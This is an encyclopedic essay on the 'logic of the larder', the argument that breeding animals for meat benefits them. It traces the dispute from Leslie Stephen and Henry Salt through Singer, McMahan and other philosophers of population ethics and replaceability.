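# The logic of the larder: is meat-eating justified by bringing animals into existence?

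## Stephen's argument, Salt's reply, and whether existence is a benefit

The logic of the larder is the argument that eating meat is justified because breeding animals for food benefits the animals, which would not otherwise exist. Matheny and Chan (2005), who reject the argument in *Human diets and animal welfare*, summarise it as the claim that we do animals a favour by buying their meat, eggs and milk, because fewer animals would live if we didn't. The English critic Leslie Stephen wrote the best-known version in the 1890s. Henry Salt, a vegetarian campaigner who attacked the idea in print for more than thirty years, gave it its name.

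Philosophers have kept returning to the argument because it raises the question of whether coming into existence can benefit anyone. That question also applies to having children and to how many people there should be. It is one of the central problems of population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist.

### Stephen's pig

Stephen made his remark in a reply to the biologist T. H. Huxley, who had claimed in a public lecture that moral progress means fighting the "cosmic process" of the struggle for existence. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, an essay in the *Contemporary Review* for August 1893, Stephen argued that the struggle already contains a good deal of cooperation. The wolf preys on sheep but also depends on their existence. Human beings can see such dependence and manage it. They keep as many sheep as they want, and the sheep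 "gets the advantage", although nobody keeps it for its own sake.

Stephen wrote that no argument for vegetarianism is as weak as the argument from humanity, because "the pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon". He argued that pigs would not exist in a wholly Jewish world. The pig dies early in return for its privileges, but in his view it "makes a good bargain of it", since it gets a superior race of beings to look after its comforts, a good sty and plenty to eat every day. Stephen reprinted the essay in 1896 in *Social Rights and Duties*, a collection mostly of addresses to London's Ethical Societies, and it was this book that Salt attacked.

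The philosopher D. G. Ritchie had meanwhile used the same thought in *Natural Rights* (1895). He wrote that "it has been well said" that a world of Jews would keep no pigs, then asked whether a world of vegetarians would keep sheep and cattle, and feed and look after them. Although Ritchie's book appeared a year before Stephen's, Stephen's argument had already been printed in 1893, so he is the most likely source of the remark, though Ritchie names nobody. Sir Herbert Maxwell had used the idea earlier still, in 1883, when he defended pigeon-shooting in the House of Commons on the ground that a "blue rock" pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all.

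### The argument in steps

Without the jokes, the reasoning comes to this:

1. Farm animals exist only because people want to eat them.
2. Their lives are worth living.
3. To give an animal a life worth living is to benefit it.
4. That benefit outweighs, or excuses, the killing at the end.
5. So people who eat meat do the animals no wrong, and may even do them a favour.

A life worth living, in premise 2, is one in which the good outweighs the bad for the one who lives it. This has little to do with how other animals live, a point Victorian writers on both sides tended to miss. The surgeon Sir Henry Thompson argued in 1898 that farm animals enjoy more comfort and safety than wild herds. Salt (1898), in *The Sanctity of Life*, answered by citing two naturalists, Alfred Russel Wallace and W. H. Hudson, who thought wild animals happy. Neither comparison shows whether a farm animal's life is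 worth living, because a pig in a sty could be better off than a wild boar and still have a wretched life, or worse off and still have a good one. Salt did better when he pointed to crammed fowls, Strasbourg geese and pigs living in filth, and asked whether these creatures should be grateful. Stephen simply assumed that the pig in the sty had a good life. Factory farming has since made that assumption much harder to defend, but the philosophical dispute is about what would follow if it were true.

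Premise 4 covers two different arguments. In the repayment version, a pig's good life compensates that same pig for its death. In the replacement version, the pig loses whatever time it had left, and the next pig in the sty makes up for the loss. The second version relies on a claim philosophers call replaceability, which is that creating another animal, with a life as good as the one cut short, makes up for painlessly killing the first.

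Robison-Greene (2022), in *Meat Replacements and the Logic of the Larder*, treats "replaceability argument" as another name for the logic of the larder. So does a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who credits Salt with the first serious discussion of it. But the repayment and replacement versions of the argument can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a farmer raises one last pig, gives it a good life, eats it and retires. The repayment version would justify this, but the replacement version would not, because no pig follows. The replacement version also doesn't need any claim about what a pig gets in return for dying, so long as the total of good lives holds steady.

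Stephen's "good bargain" is a claim about one pig, but within a few sentences he slid into an argument about the total amount of life. He looked forward to "a greater amount of life supported on the planet", which he thought everyone but a pessimist would count as a gain. Salt answered this second argument as well, pointing out that land under grain and fruit feeds more people than land under cattle, so an England given over to livestock would hold more bullocks and fewer human beings.

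### Salt's objections

Salt reviewed Stephen's book in June 1896, returned to it that December, and was still writing to newspapers about the argument in 1928. In an 1896 article, as he later quoted it, he called the argument "the metaphysical argument, beloved of learned men". By 1914, in the title essay of *The Humanities of Diet*, he was calling it "the logic of the larder". The same book includes a separate short piece titled "The Logic of the Larder".

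Much of what Salt wrote is ridicule, some of it about motive: the philosopher first decides to eat the pig and then looks for a moral reason. Robison-Greene makes the same point about the modern industry, where hardly anyone starts raising animals in order to give them life. This is true, and Stephen had conceded as much about his sheep, but it doesn't count against premise 3. A landlord who installs a lift in order to raise the rent still benefits the fourth-floor tenant who has trouble walking, even if the landlord deserves no thanks for it.

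A more basic objection to the bargain is that the animal never agreed to it. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (December 1896), Salt has the pig protest that nobody consulted it about entering the world, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery". When Thompson wrote two years later that mankind accepts life as a precious heritage, Salt objected to the word "accepts", since one can accept only what one could have refused. Stephen ought to have agreed, because he had argued earlier in his own essay that no creature can complain of injustice in being a monkey when another is a man. Such a complaint, he reasoned, would suppose that both had existed before their creation and already had claims. A creature with no claims before its creation cannot have struck a bargain then either, so the "good bargain" can only be a figure of speech.

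That refutes the idea that the pig owes us its death, but the pig may still have received something good. People often benefit from things they never agreed to, as an infant does from a vaccination. So "excuses" in premise 4 is hard to defend if the excuse is a debt, but "outweighs" has not yet been refuted.

Salt also thought that the argument would excuse too much. Fox-hunters said that the fox would have died out in England without them. Experimenters could say the same of the guinea pigs they bred, and slave-breeders of the people they bred. In *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist*, the June review, Salt added that a father might claim the right to kill and eat his children on Stephen's grounds. By 1898 he had added the example of an ogre scientific enough to rear his own victims, and he argued that Stephen and Thompson would have to canonise the ogre.

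The charge was especially strong against W. R. Inge, Dean of St Paul's. Inge had written that animals have as good a right to the planet as we do, and that killing them for pleasure is barbarous. In the same passage he repeated Stephen's point about the pig, with pork in place of bacon. Salt (1923) pointed out in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* that the field sports Inge condemned are defended with exactly this argument.

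Some of these cases prove less than Salt supposed. He said that once we count birth as a benefit to an animal, we can justify almost any treatment of it. But premise 2 rules out much of that treatment. If an experimenter makes the guinea pig's life worse than worthless, the experimenter has given it no benefit to set against the pain.

A happy childhood followed by a painless death at the age of ten would satisfy premises 1 to 3, but no one thinks the parents may kill the child. A defender of the larder therefore has to explain why premise 4 holds for pigs and fails for children. The usual explanation is a difference in their minds. Thompson said that an animal does not foresee its death. Robison-Greene describes the present-day version, that human beings have a sense of their own past and future that farm animals lack. She doubts that the line is so clean, because animals plan, avoid death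 and in many species grieve. Salt's answer to Thompson was weak. He quoted a sweeping passage by the archaeologist Flinders Petrie about peoples supposedly indifferent to death. Whoever is right about minds, the explanation has nothing to do with who brought whom into existence. Parents bring their children into existence just as farmers do pigs, and this does not entitle them to kill their children.

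### Good for the animal, or better for it

Salt cared most about his objection to premise 3. He argued that we can describe an existing life as happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing", so nobody can compare the two. He liked to quote W. E. Forster's retort to Maxwell in the pigeon debate, that the House had to consider a blue rock pigeon in existence, not one before existence. He also cited Lucretius, who had asked what harm it would have done us never to have been born. In the 1914 piece he allowed that a living person may feel that he would rather have lived than not, but argued that the person must already exist to make that judgment. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that, from the animals' point of view, a violent death is presumably better than never having existed. In *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, Salt (1928) replied that no animal has a point of view before it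 is born, and that our duties to it begin at birth.

Salt was partly right, but he concluded too much. In *Eating Animals the Nice Way* (2008), the American moral philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes the claim that existing is *better for* an animal than never existing from the claim that existing is *good for* it. Salt treated the two as one.

Let W stand for the well-being in an animal's whole life, the good minus the bad. If a certain pig exists, W might be +10. If the pig never exists, W is undefined, because there is no pig for it to belong to. We therefore can't say that existing is better for the pig than never existing, since that would require comparing two values of W. But existing can still be good for the pig, which requires only that its life contain more good than bad (W > 0). Salt granted this much when he said that we can call existence happy or unhappy.

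McMahan therefore holds that existing can be good or bad for an animal, but not better or worse for it than never existing. He adds that no one has an interest in being created. Premise 3 is then true if "benefit" means giving the pig something good, and false if it means leaving the pig better off than it would have been. The difference matters to the larder argument because a hungry man is worse off if I fail to feed him, but if nobody breeds the pig, there is no pig to be worse off, so a vegetarian who declines to bring pigs into being deprives no pig of anything.

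If a Strasbourg goose's life holds far more pain than pleasure, Salt plainly wanted to say that breeding the goose was bad for it. He can't say so if he is right that we can say nothing at all about the value of coming to exist, but McMahan's distinction also lets us call the goose's existence bad for it. We then need to explain why a life that is bad for the goose gives us a reason not to create it, while a life that is good for the pig gives us no reason to create the pig. Most people think we have strong reason not to create miserable lives and little or none to create happy ones, a view philosophers call the Asymmetry. Peter Singer at first sided with Salt, but came to doubt him over the difficulty of explaining this difference.

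Nils Holtug, in *On the Value of Coming into Existence* (2001), defends the comparison Salt thought absurd. He argues that in a world without the pig, nothing good or bad happens to it, so that world has zero value for the pig, and +10 is more than zero. Tatjana Višak, in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), denies that creation benefits anyone. On her view, to benefit a being is to make it better off than it would otherwise have been, and a being that would otherwise not have existed would have had no level of welfare. Having no level of welfare is different from having zero welfare, as a pig would if its pleasures and pains exactly cancelled.

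The standard objection to Holtug's side is that if existing is better for the pig than never existing, then never existing should be worse for the pig, but if it had never existed, there would have been no pig for this to be worse for. A defender can answer that the comparison has to hold only in a world that contains the pig. That seems coherent, but it does little to help the meat-eater's case, because although the living pig may have benefited from being bred, not breeding it would have left no one with a complaint.

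To show that abstaining from meat is a harm, a defender would need a stronger claim, such as Holtug's suggestion that failing to come into existence can, in a sense, harm someone. That is hard to believe, because the victims would include every child whom any couple decided against having. Višak's view that creation neither benefits nor harms also has a difficulty. It implies that the wrong must lie in what people do to the goose once it is alive, which is where Salt put it in 1928. This works when the farmer's treatment causes the misery, but less well when an animal's breeding alone guarantees it a painful life, however kindly its owner behaves.

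Nick Zangwill tries to do without the comparison. In *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat* (2021), where he defends eating animals that have had good lives, he replies to McMahan that a happy animal's existence can be good without being good for anyone. The reason to bring it about would be impersonal, meaning that it rests on making the world better, not on making things better for a particular individual. This idea is coherent. Many people think a planet with contented animals is better than a lifeless one, without thinking it is better for the animals that would otherwise not exist.

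But if the good of existence is not a good for anyone in particular, the pig has not benefited from being created, so the repayment version has no benefit to count as compensation for killing it. Only the replacement version can use the kind of good Zangwill describes, because that version concerns the total amount of good.

### Which pig has the interest?

Stephen's sentence depends on the word "interest", and an interest has to belong to somebody at some time. A pig alive today exists because people wanted bacon many months ago, which led a farmer to breed its mother. Today's demand cannot create a pig that already exists, but it does give the farmer a reason to breed another litter and to send this pig to the butcher.

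It also gives the farmer a reason to feed the pig in the meantime, so Stephen had a point about the attendants' concern for the animal's health. If demand for pork collapsed overnight, the pig might fare badly. But the farmer feeds the pig for the sake of its carcass, and if the pig could choose, it would rather be fed by someone who didn't want to eat it.

Next year's pigs cannot have an interest in the demand for bacon, since they do not exist, and McMahan's point applies to them. The pigs already eaten no longer have interests. Salt saw this problem with the dates and joked about it, picturing Stephen pausing at a butcher's window to congratulate a carcass. Stephen had been this pig's benefactor by eating part of its predecessor, and would now be some unborn pig's benefactor by eating part of this one. Each pig in the sequence owes its life to an earlier meal and gets nothing from the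 meal it becomes. If its life has been good, it may have cause to be glad of the earlier demand, and Salt himself allowed in 1928 that an animal, once born, might consider itself fortunate. But that does not give the pig a stake in people wanting bacon now.

The interest could instead belong to pigs in general, and Zangwill's case leans this way, since he speaks of a practice that has benefited animals of a certain kind, but it is individual pigs that are fed, housed and slaughtered. Stephen drew this distinction clearly when discussing other species. Two pages before his remark about the pig, he objected that people talk as if the extinction of a race meant suffering in the way that the slaughter of an individual does: "A corporation may be suppressed without injury to its members." Boys who learned to take every egg in a district might wipe out a species of bird without making any bird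 suffer. If people lost their taste for bacon, pigs could die out in a similar way as farmers bred fewer of them each year, and by Stephen's own reasoning no pig need be the worse for it.

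## Singer on whether one animal can replace another

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), has changed his mind about the logic of the larder more than once. In 1975 he agreed with Salt that nobody can benefit a being by bringing it into existence. Delon's *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* recounts that Singer gave up this view while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), under the influence of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. He then held that animals are replaceable if they are not self-conscious. A self-conscious being is aware of itself as existing over time, and so can want to go on living.

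Singer has always been a utilitarian: he judges acts by their consequences for everyone affected, animals included. He never thought that replaceability justified eating meat from ordinary shops. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), he allowed that in particular circumstances there may be no direct utilitarian objection to eating some animals, but he denied that people who rely on the usual commercial sources are in those circumstances. He also objected indirectly that people who kill animals for the taste of their flesh come to think of them as things to use, and then don't look hard at small changes in the animals' living conditions that keep meat cheap. He admitted that this was a slippery slope argument, of a kind he had criticised in the debate over euthanasia.

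### Two ways of counting

Whether one happy animal can replace another depends on whose well-being we count. In *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) distinguishes two answers a utilitarian can give. On the total view, we should maximise the sum of well-being, including by creating new beings. On the prior existence view, we should count only the well-being of those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. A calf due next month therefore counts if it will be born whatever we decide, but a calf that a farmer is only thinking of breeding does not.

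In this invented example, a pasture has room for one pig at a time over ten years. Each year of life there is worth +1 to the pig. A pig left alone lives the full ten years, and a pig raised for pork lives two. In the last column, each slaughter subtracts 0.5 for the pig's fear and pain.

| Use of the pasture | Total if slaughter is painless | Total if each slaughter costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One pig, left alive for ten years | 10 | 10 |
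| Five pigs in turn, each killed at two | 10 | 7.5 |
| No pigs | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, one old pig and five young ones are equally good if slaughter is painless. This is the pure form of replaceability. If slaughter is painful, whether raising the five pigs is better depends on the alternative. They are better than an empty pasture by 7.5 but worse than one pig left alive by 2.5. Stephen compared his pig only with the empty pasture.

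A defender can reply that nobody will pay to keep a pig for ten years. As Delon puts the argument, selling the meat makes it affordable to raise the next animal. That may well be true when the farmer is deciding whether to stock the pasture. But on the pig's second birthday, the farmer could leave it alive. It would then have eight more years, worth 8, while killing it and continuing with four more pigs would give 5.5.

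These figures assume that a pig enjoys every year equally. If pigs enjoy life more when young, so that each year of the slaughtered pigs' lives is worth 1.25, the five pigs' total is 12.5 before counting the slaughter and 10 after, the same as the old pig's. If each of their years is worth more than 1.25, the total view requires the slaughter (leaving aside effects on people). R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford, accepted this sort of conclusion. According to Delon, he thought replacing animals is obligatory when it gives the best result. R. G. Frey, another utilitarian, pointed out the same consequence in a published comment on Singer's chapter and added that it would also apply to humans unless Singer could find a relevant difference.

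The prior existence view gives different answers. The happiness of future pigs is no reason to breed them, because no pig yet exists whose well-being counts. Once a two-year-old pig is in the pasture, its eight remaining years count in full, while the years its replacement would live are ignored. Killing it is then a loss of 8, or 8.5 with the pain included. Only benefits to those who exist anyway, such as the people who eat the pork, could outweigh that loss.

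The view has a serious fault, even though that result looks good for vegetarians. Suppose each year in the pasture were worth −1 because the pigs were in constant pain. The view would still give us no reason, on the pigs' account, not to breed them, because before breeding there would be no pig whose well-being counted.

### Why Singer gave up Salt's position

Parfit's best-known case concerns two women. One is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life considerably worse, though still worth living. She can cure it by taking a pill with no side effects. The other woman has not yet conceived. If she conceives within the next three months, her child will have the same defect, and no pill will help. If she waits, she will have a healthy child. Suppose the first woman doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait. Singer agrees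 with Parfit that both act wrongly, and thinks their acts are equally wrong if waiting would have been no harder than taking the pill.

Unlike the child whose mother refused the pill, the child whose mother refused to wait can't complain that she would have been better off had her mother chosen differently, because waiting would have produced a different child, from a different egg and sperm. This is an instance of what philosophers call the non-identity problem, in which an act seems wrong even though everyone it seems to wrong would otherwise never have existed. On the prior existence view, it's hard to say what the impatient mother did wrong. Singer thinks we can explain it only by giving weight to the life of the healthy child she could have had.

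Singer makes the same point about the climate. If we go on burning fossil fuels, people in later centuries will have worse lives than people would have had under a greener policy. But the choice of policy also changes who meets whom and who has children, so the people living in the damaged world would not have existed under the greener policy. Singer thinks that even if we left them a document explaining this, we would still have acted wrongly, and that we can say so only by comparing their lives with the lives of people who will never exist. He asks "But why not?" in response to Salt's instruction never to argue "from the abyss of the nonexistent".

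Singer also found it difficult to explain the Asymmetry. If we have little or no reason to create happy lives, the argument for the larder is badly weakened, because a farmer would be to blame for the misery of pigs bred to live in pain but would earn no credit for breeding happy pigs to set against killing them. In 2006 Singer and Jim Mason wrote that sound explanations for treating misery and happiness so differently are "extraordinarily difficult to find", a remark Delon quotes. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), Singer recalled that he had once dismissed the idea of benefiting a nonexistent being as nonsense, and said he was now "less sure".

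This casts doubt on Salt's view without doing much to support Stephen's. Someone might give up the Asymmetry and agree that creating happy pigs is good, but still think it optional, as most people think having children is. The larder argument also requires that the good of creating one pig can cancel the loss of killing another.

### Animals that want to go on living

In all three editions of *Practical Ethics* (1979, 1993 and 2011), Singer tried to accept this further claim for some animals but not for people. At one stage he suggested applying the total view to beings that are not self-conscious and the prior existence view to those that are. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (Persson, 1995) notes that Singer dropped this idea in the 1993 edition because he thought preference utilitarianism alone could justify the distinction. Preference utilitarians aim to satisfy preferences,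 whereas hedonistic utilitarians aim at pleasure and the absence of pain.

A being with no idea of its own future cannot prefer to go on living, so a painless death does not thwart any of its preferences. Singer compares its death to falling asleep. Such an animal falls asleep with no expectations and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. If someone killed a group of these animals in their sleep and replaced them with similar ones, this would be no different, from the animals' own perspective, from waking up again. For them, he writes, "birth and death cancel each other out". By contrast, a person who wants to finish her studies or see her children grow up loses something that the birth of a stranger does not restore.

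Singer accepts that the killed animal would have had more pleasure if it had lived, and that losing this pleasure lowers the total. But he thinks the pleasure of another animal can replace it. He also thinks that being replaceable does not make an animal's suffering matter less.

This position may not cover the animals people actually eat. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, reads the 1993 edition as giving the benefit of the doubt to chickens at least, though probably not to fish, and observes that this would rule out rearing most of the animals we commonly eat. In another of the published comments on the 2011 chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen argued that an interest in anything in the future brings with it an interest in staying alive long enough to get it. A cow walking towards greener grass wants to get there, and if someone painlessly kills her on the way, her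 desire goes unsatisfied, whether or not she has any concept of death. Gruen argued that hens, pigs and cattle all have interests in the future, even if they don't look far ahead.

There is some evidence that hens can desire something in the future. Allegri (2025), in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics*, describes research in which chickens got a little food if they pecked a coloured button at once and learned to wait 22 seconds to get more. This doesn't show that a chicken thinks of itself as an individual with a future, but Gruen's argument requires only that it have a desire of this kind.

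Singer largely conceded. He replied that the capacity to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that painlessly killing an animal with the kind of anticipation Gruen described is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a longer and clearer view of its future. So the disagreement is now about how much weight such interests have. A desire to reach the next patch of grass seems to protect a cow only weakly, since a farmer could let her eat first and kill her when she dozes off. But if cows remember one another and look forward to things over days, killing one would thwart some interest no matter when the farmer did it.

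### Hart's objection and the debit reply

H. L. A. Hart, the philosopher of law, reviewed the first edition of *Practical Ethics* and argued that Singer's distinction between persons and other animals would fail. Preference utilitarians still aim to maximize the satisfaction of preferences. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If one person who wants to live is killed, and another is created whose equally strong desire to live will be satisfied, the total satisfaction is the same.

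Singer answered that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating a new one to satisfy it is in itself neither good nor bad. If a man is thirsty, we have a reason to give him water, but having plenty of water gives us no reason to make him thirsty. People sometimes take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but they do so because they already want the pleasure of the meal. On what Singer calls the debit view, creating a preference is like entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it cancels the debt. A new person whose desires are all satisfied brings the ledger back to zero, so she can't make up for her predecessor's thwarted desire to live.

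The debit view would also explain the Asymmetry. A miserable child has many desires that nobody can satisfy, which leaves a large debt, while a happy child leaves none. But Singer himself saw that nobody gets everything they want, so even the best life leaves a small debt, and the view implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

To avoid this, he added a second kind of value in 2011, one that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. He asked readers to compare a universe with no sentient life with a universe of several billion people who have love, friendship, knowledge and satisfying work, but die with some wishes unfulfilled. It seemed obvious to him that the peopled universe is better. He said a universe containing only happy sheep, which graze, breed and die swiftly without suffering, is also better than the lifeless one. On this view, a life can be worth creating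 for the good things in it, even though creating a desire and then satisfying it adds no value.

The legal philosopher Leslie Francis objected that credits elsewhere in the ledger could outweigh a debit, and Singer agreed. He said he had meant only that creating a new being with an equally good life does not make up for killing one that wants to live. He accepted that his argument does not rule out killing a being to replace it with one whose life would be much better, which was a large concession.

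### McMahan's critique

McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view fails, and that Singer's defence against Hart therefore fails too. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires matter only if we are going to be alive anyway, as the desire for water usually does. Others, called categorical desires, give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to write a book. Singer's thirst example fits the first kind. But we start life with no categorical desires and acquire them as we grow up. If satisfying them only brought us back to zero, no one could get above zero by getting what they want. Since some desires are always frustrated, no life would be worth living.

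Singer's answer was the second kind of value, the good things in a life that don't depend on preferences. McMahan asks how this value weighs against frustrated desires, and finds that Singer is in trouble either way:

- Suppose it can outweigh them. Then it is permissible to have children, since the love and happiness in their lives make up for the desires they never satisfy. But then the happiness in new lives could also outweigh one existing person's frustrated desire to go on living. Persons would be replaceable, if not one for one, then many for one.
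- Suppose it can't, because no amount of it outweighs a frustrated desire. Then persons are safe from replacement, but it is wrong to have children, since every child will have some desires that go unsatisfied.

Someone could try to avoid this conclusion by saying that a good may make up for a frustration within one life but not across two. Many people believe something like this, but it is hard for a utilitarian to defend, because utilitarians add up gains and losses across different lives.

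McMahan also rejects Singer's use of the two women. Each will have one child whatever she does, so the number of people who exist is the same, and the choice is only about how well off they are. Parfit called this a same-number choice. Replacement is a different-number choice, because a new individual comes into being only if we kill the existing one. We can therefore agree that a woman should wait and have a healthier child without accepting that a new life can make up for ending an existing one.

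McMahan compares lifespans to show how far apart the judgements are. Parfit thought that the reason to create someone who will live to 80, instead of someone else who will live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80, since 20 years are at stake in both cases. Sixty years are at stake both in saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 and in creating a new person who will live to 60. But it is hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the 20-year-old, and Parfit never said that it was.

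This objection seems right, and it matters a good deal for the logic of the larder, because the example of the two women did much to move Singer away from Salt's view. The example is a strong reason to reject the prior existence view as a complete account of what matters. It would help a farmer choose between breeding a healthy pig and breeding a lame one, but it does not bear on whether the farmer may kill a healthy pig to make room for another.

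### Singer's later doubt

Singer (2025) did not defend the 2011 position in his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, the issue that included McMahan's article. He wrote that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" it creates for him. He explained that he had begun to doubt preference utilitarianism at about the time the book was due at the publisher. He has since become a hedonistic utilitarian and defended that view with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

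They wrote there, in a passage that Zuolo quotes, that for a hedonist the difference between beings with and without self-awareness is "not intrinsically significant". On this view, killing a human being is usually worse than killing an animal because it causes more grief and more fear among others. The protection that Singer developed for self-conscious beings over three editions now depends on these side effects. Delon concludes that on this theory persons are replaceable too, though not as easily as other animals.

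But hedonism alone doesn't settle whether one animal can replace another. A hedonist who held the prior existence view would say that no sentient being is replaceable, since the pleasure in a life we might create would give us no reason to create it. McMahan points out that the answer depends on whether we count the good of possible beings, and that it makes little difference whether that good is pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. In *Animal Liberation Now*, Singer wrote that he remained in doubt about whether it is good to create beings who can be expected to live happily, and whether this can justify killing them.

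### A weaker form of replaceability

McMahan nevertheless sees some truth in Singer's view. Many people believe that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and poor, the pregnant woman has a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive again. Anyone who believes this already accepts that some human beings are replaceable. McMahan adds that if they believe it of a fetus late in pregnancy, then to be consistent they should also believe it of a premature infant at the same or an earlier stage of development. Singer had accepted a similar consequence by 1985, and it made him notorious.

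McMahan's explanation rests on the strength of an individual's interest in its own future, which depends on how good that future will be and how closely the individual is connected to its later self through such things as memory, desire and character. A newborn infant has hardly any such connections beyond the continuity of its consciousness, so its interest in going on living is weak, while a person's is normally strong. McMahan also thinks we have more reason to give someone a good they have an interest in than to produce the same good by creating somebody new. The prospect of a new life can therefore outweigh the reason not to kill only when the individual's interest in going on living is weak.

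Enough new happy people might still outweigh even one person's strong interest in living. McMahan therefore abandons utilitarianism at this point. He holds that a higher total is not enough to override the moral constraints against killing, and that the strength of these constraints depends on a being's moral status, which in turn depends on its psychological capacities. Constraints and interests both protect persons strongly but protect animals that are not self-conscious less, so these animals can be replaceable even though they have interests and moral status.

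This gives a farmer much less justification for killing animals than Singer's original claim did. The animal's interest in living always counts against killing it, in addition to the happiness lost, so a replacement that is only as happy does not make up for the killing. In McMahan's main example, the life cut short would have been poor and the new life would be better, but the pig in the pasture has eight good years ahead of it and the next pig will be no happier.

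## Whether giving an animal a good life justifies killing it

Suppose a pig has had a good life, creating it was good, and the farmer who bred it now wants to kill it. The repayment version of the larder argument holds that the life already given makes the killing acceptable. Philosophers have tested this claim by imagining human beings created on the same terms.

### Organ banks

Singer imagines that parents can have each newborn child cloned, so that the clone can later supply the child with organs. The clones grow in artificial wombs and live apart from other people so that the parents don't become attached to them. Technicians alter them as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. They live happily until they are humanely killed, usually when the original child has grown up, and the money from their organs funds more clones. Only a Buddhist group objects. Leslie Stephen's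 argument could be used to answer the Buddhists, since the clones would have the strongest interest in the demand for organs because they would not exist without it.

McMahan describes a similar scheme for people with ordinary minds. In a crowded world, people are allowed to have a child only when someone dies, and many patients are dying because they can't get a transplant. The community agrees to allow some extra births, on condition that doctors painlessly kill the people born this way at fifty and give their organs to patients under thirty. The extra people have lives well worth living and would otherwise never have existed, and the patients gain more than the donors lose. McMahan thinks the scheme would clearly be wrong.

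His case shows that, at least with people, giving someone a good life on condition of an early death does not entitle the giver to enforce the condition. McMahan accepts the usual reply that persons have rights that animals lack. He asks us to imagine painlessly killing one chimpanzee so that its organs can save two five-year-old children. Most people would allow this, though almost nobody would allow killing one five-year-old to save two others. If these judgments are right, even chimpanzees lack the rights that protect persons, and the case of the deaths at fifty doesn't settle what we may do to pigs.

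The reply works less well against Singer's clones. McMahan connects rights with capacities such as self-consciousness, autonomy and rationality, which the clones don't have. A defender of the larder could object to the stunting instead of the killing, since each embryo would otherwise have developed a normal mind. But we can suppose that the technicians altered the cell before there was an embryo, and most people would still think it wrong to kill the clone. The defender must then either accept the organ bank or say that being human protects the clone, whatever its mind is like. Singer calls the second answer speciesist. Many people will give it anyway, but it doesn't depend on the clone having had a good life.

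### One animal and twenty diners

McMahan uses the term "benign carnivorism" for eating animals that farmers have reared humanely and killed painlessly. He assumes that these animals live at least as well as they would in the wild and for a good part of their natural lifespan, and that equally happy animals replace them. He also concedes that the animals lack the rights of persons, and argues against killing them by comparing interests.

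McMahan's example is an animal that would provide one meal each for twenty people. They will not go hungry if it lives, so the only reason to kill it is the extra pleasure of eating meat rather than an equally good meal made from plants. McMahan thinks this extra pleasure is slight, and it lasts only the few minutes spent tasting the meat. The animal stands to lose several years of life, with several meals a day. McMahan's answer to the objection that a philosopher is bound to underrate the pleasure of eating is that animals enjoy eating too, so the more this pleasure is worth, the more the animal loses.

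Twenty meals is a low figure for a large animal. A steer might provide a thousand portions, and if each gave someone ten minutes of slightly greater pleasure, the total would come to about a week. That still seems small compared with several years of the animal's life. The comparison's weak point is that McMahan discounts the animal's loss for its loose connection to its future self but doesn't say how large the discount should be. If the discount were nearly total, the diners' pleasure might outweigh the animal's loss.

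But a discount that large is hard to reconcile with how people treat their pets. As McMahan points out, they put pets through painful operations to save their lives, which would make no sense unless the good years afterwards counted for a lot. *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* (Browning and Veit, 2020) likewise argues that even painless slaughter harms an animal, because it takes away good experiences the animal would have had.

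### Whether past benefits count

A farmer might reply that the animal would never have lived without the farm. McMahan answers that once the animal exists, it has an interest in staying alive, and the good that the farm has done it "cannot be cited as credit from which the killing can now be debited". Otherwise, he says, as Salt did before him, parents could justify killing their children.

This argument is too quick when applied to animals, because the defender has already said that children have rights and pigs don't. In *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, Mund (2023) looks for a principle that would make it permissible to slaughter an animal because it has had a good life. He rejects the idea that an act is permissible because it belongs to a practice that made the animal better off. His counterexamples involve only animals, and he assumes for the sake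 of argument that animals have no rights. In one, pet owners give their dogs and cats happy lives but painlessly kill them when a long holiday or a house move makes them inconvenient, and buy new ones later. In another, dairy cows could live for twenty happy years but give milk for only five. Sanctuaries would take them at no cost to the farmers, who already earn a decent living, but the farmers slaughter them to make a little more money. These animals would not have existed without the practice, yet killing them for such small gains seems wrong.

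A defender of the practice could say that we should judge it as a whole, since the killing is only one part of something that is good for the animals. McMahan replies with an example from nuclear deterrence. It might be permissible to build a device that retaliates automatically, if this made an attack much less likely. It might also be permissible to threaten retaliation. But if the enemy attacked anyway, annihilating its country would serve no purpose, and the reasons for making the threat would not permit carrying it out. McMahan concludes that we have to judge each act by the reasons that apply when someone does it.

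Slaughter does serve a purpose, however, because it keeps the farm in business and so leads to more animals with good lives. Mund distinguishes this reason from the supposed reason that the animal has already benefited. He imagines fostering cats that a shelter would otherwise kill. The shelter will stop sending him cats unless he declaws each one before its adoption. Declawing harms the cat, but saving later cats may justify it. If the shelter made no such demand and he declawed the cats out of habit, nothing would justify it, although the cats would have benefited just as much from the fostering. So any justification for declawing comes from saving later cats.

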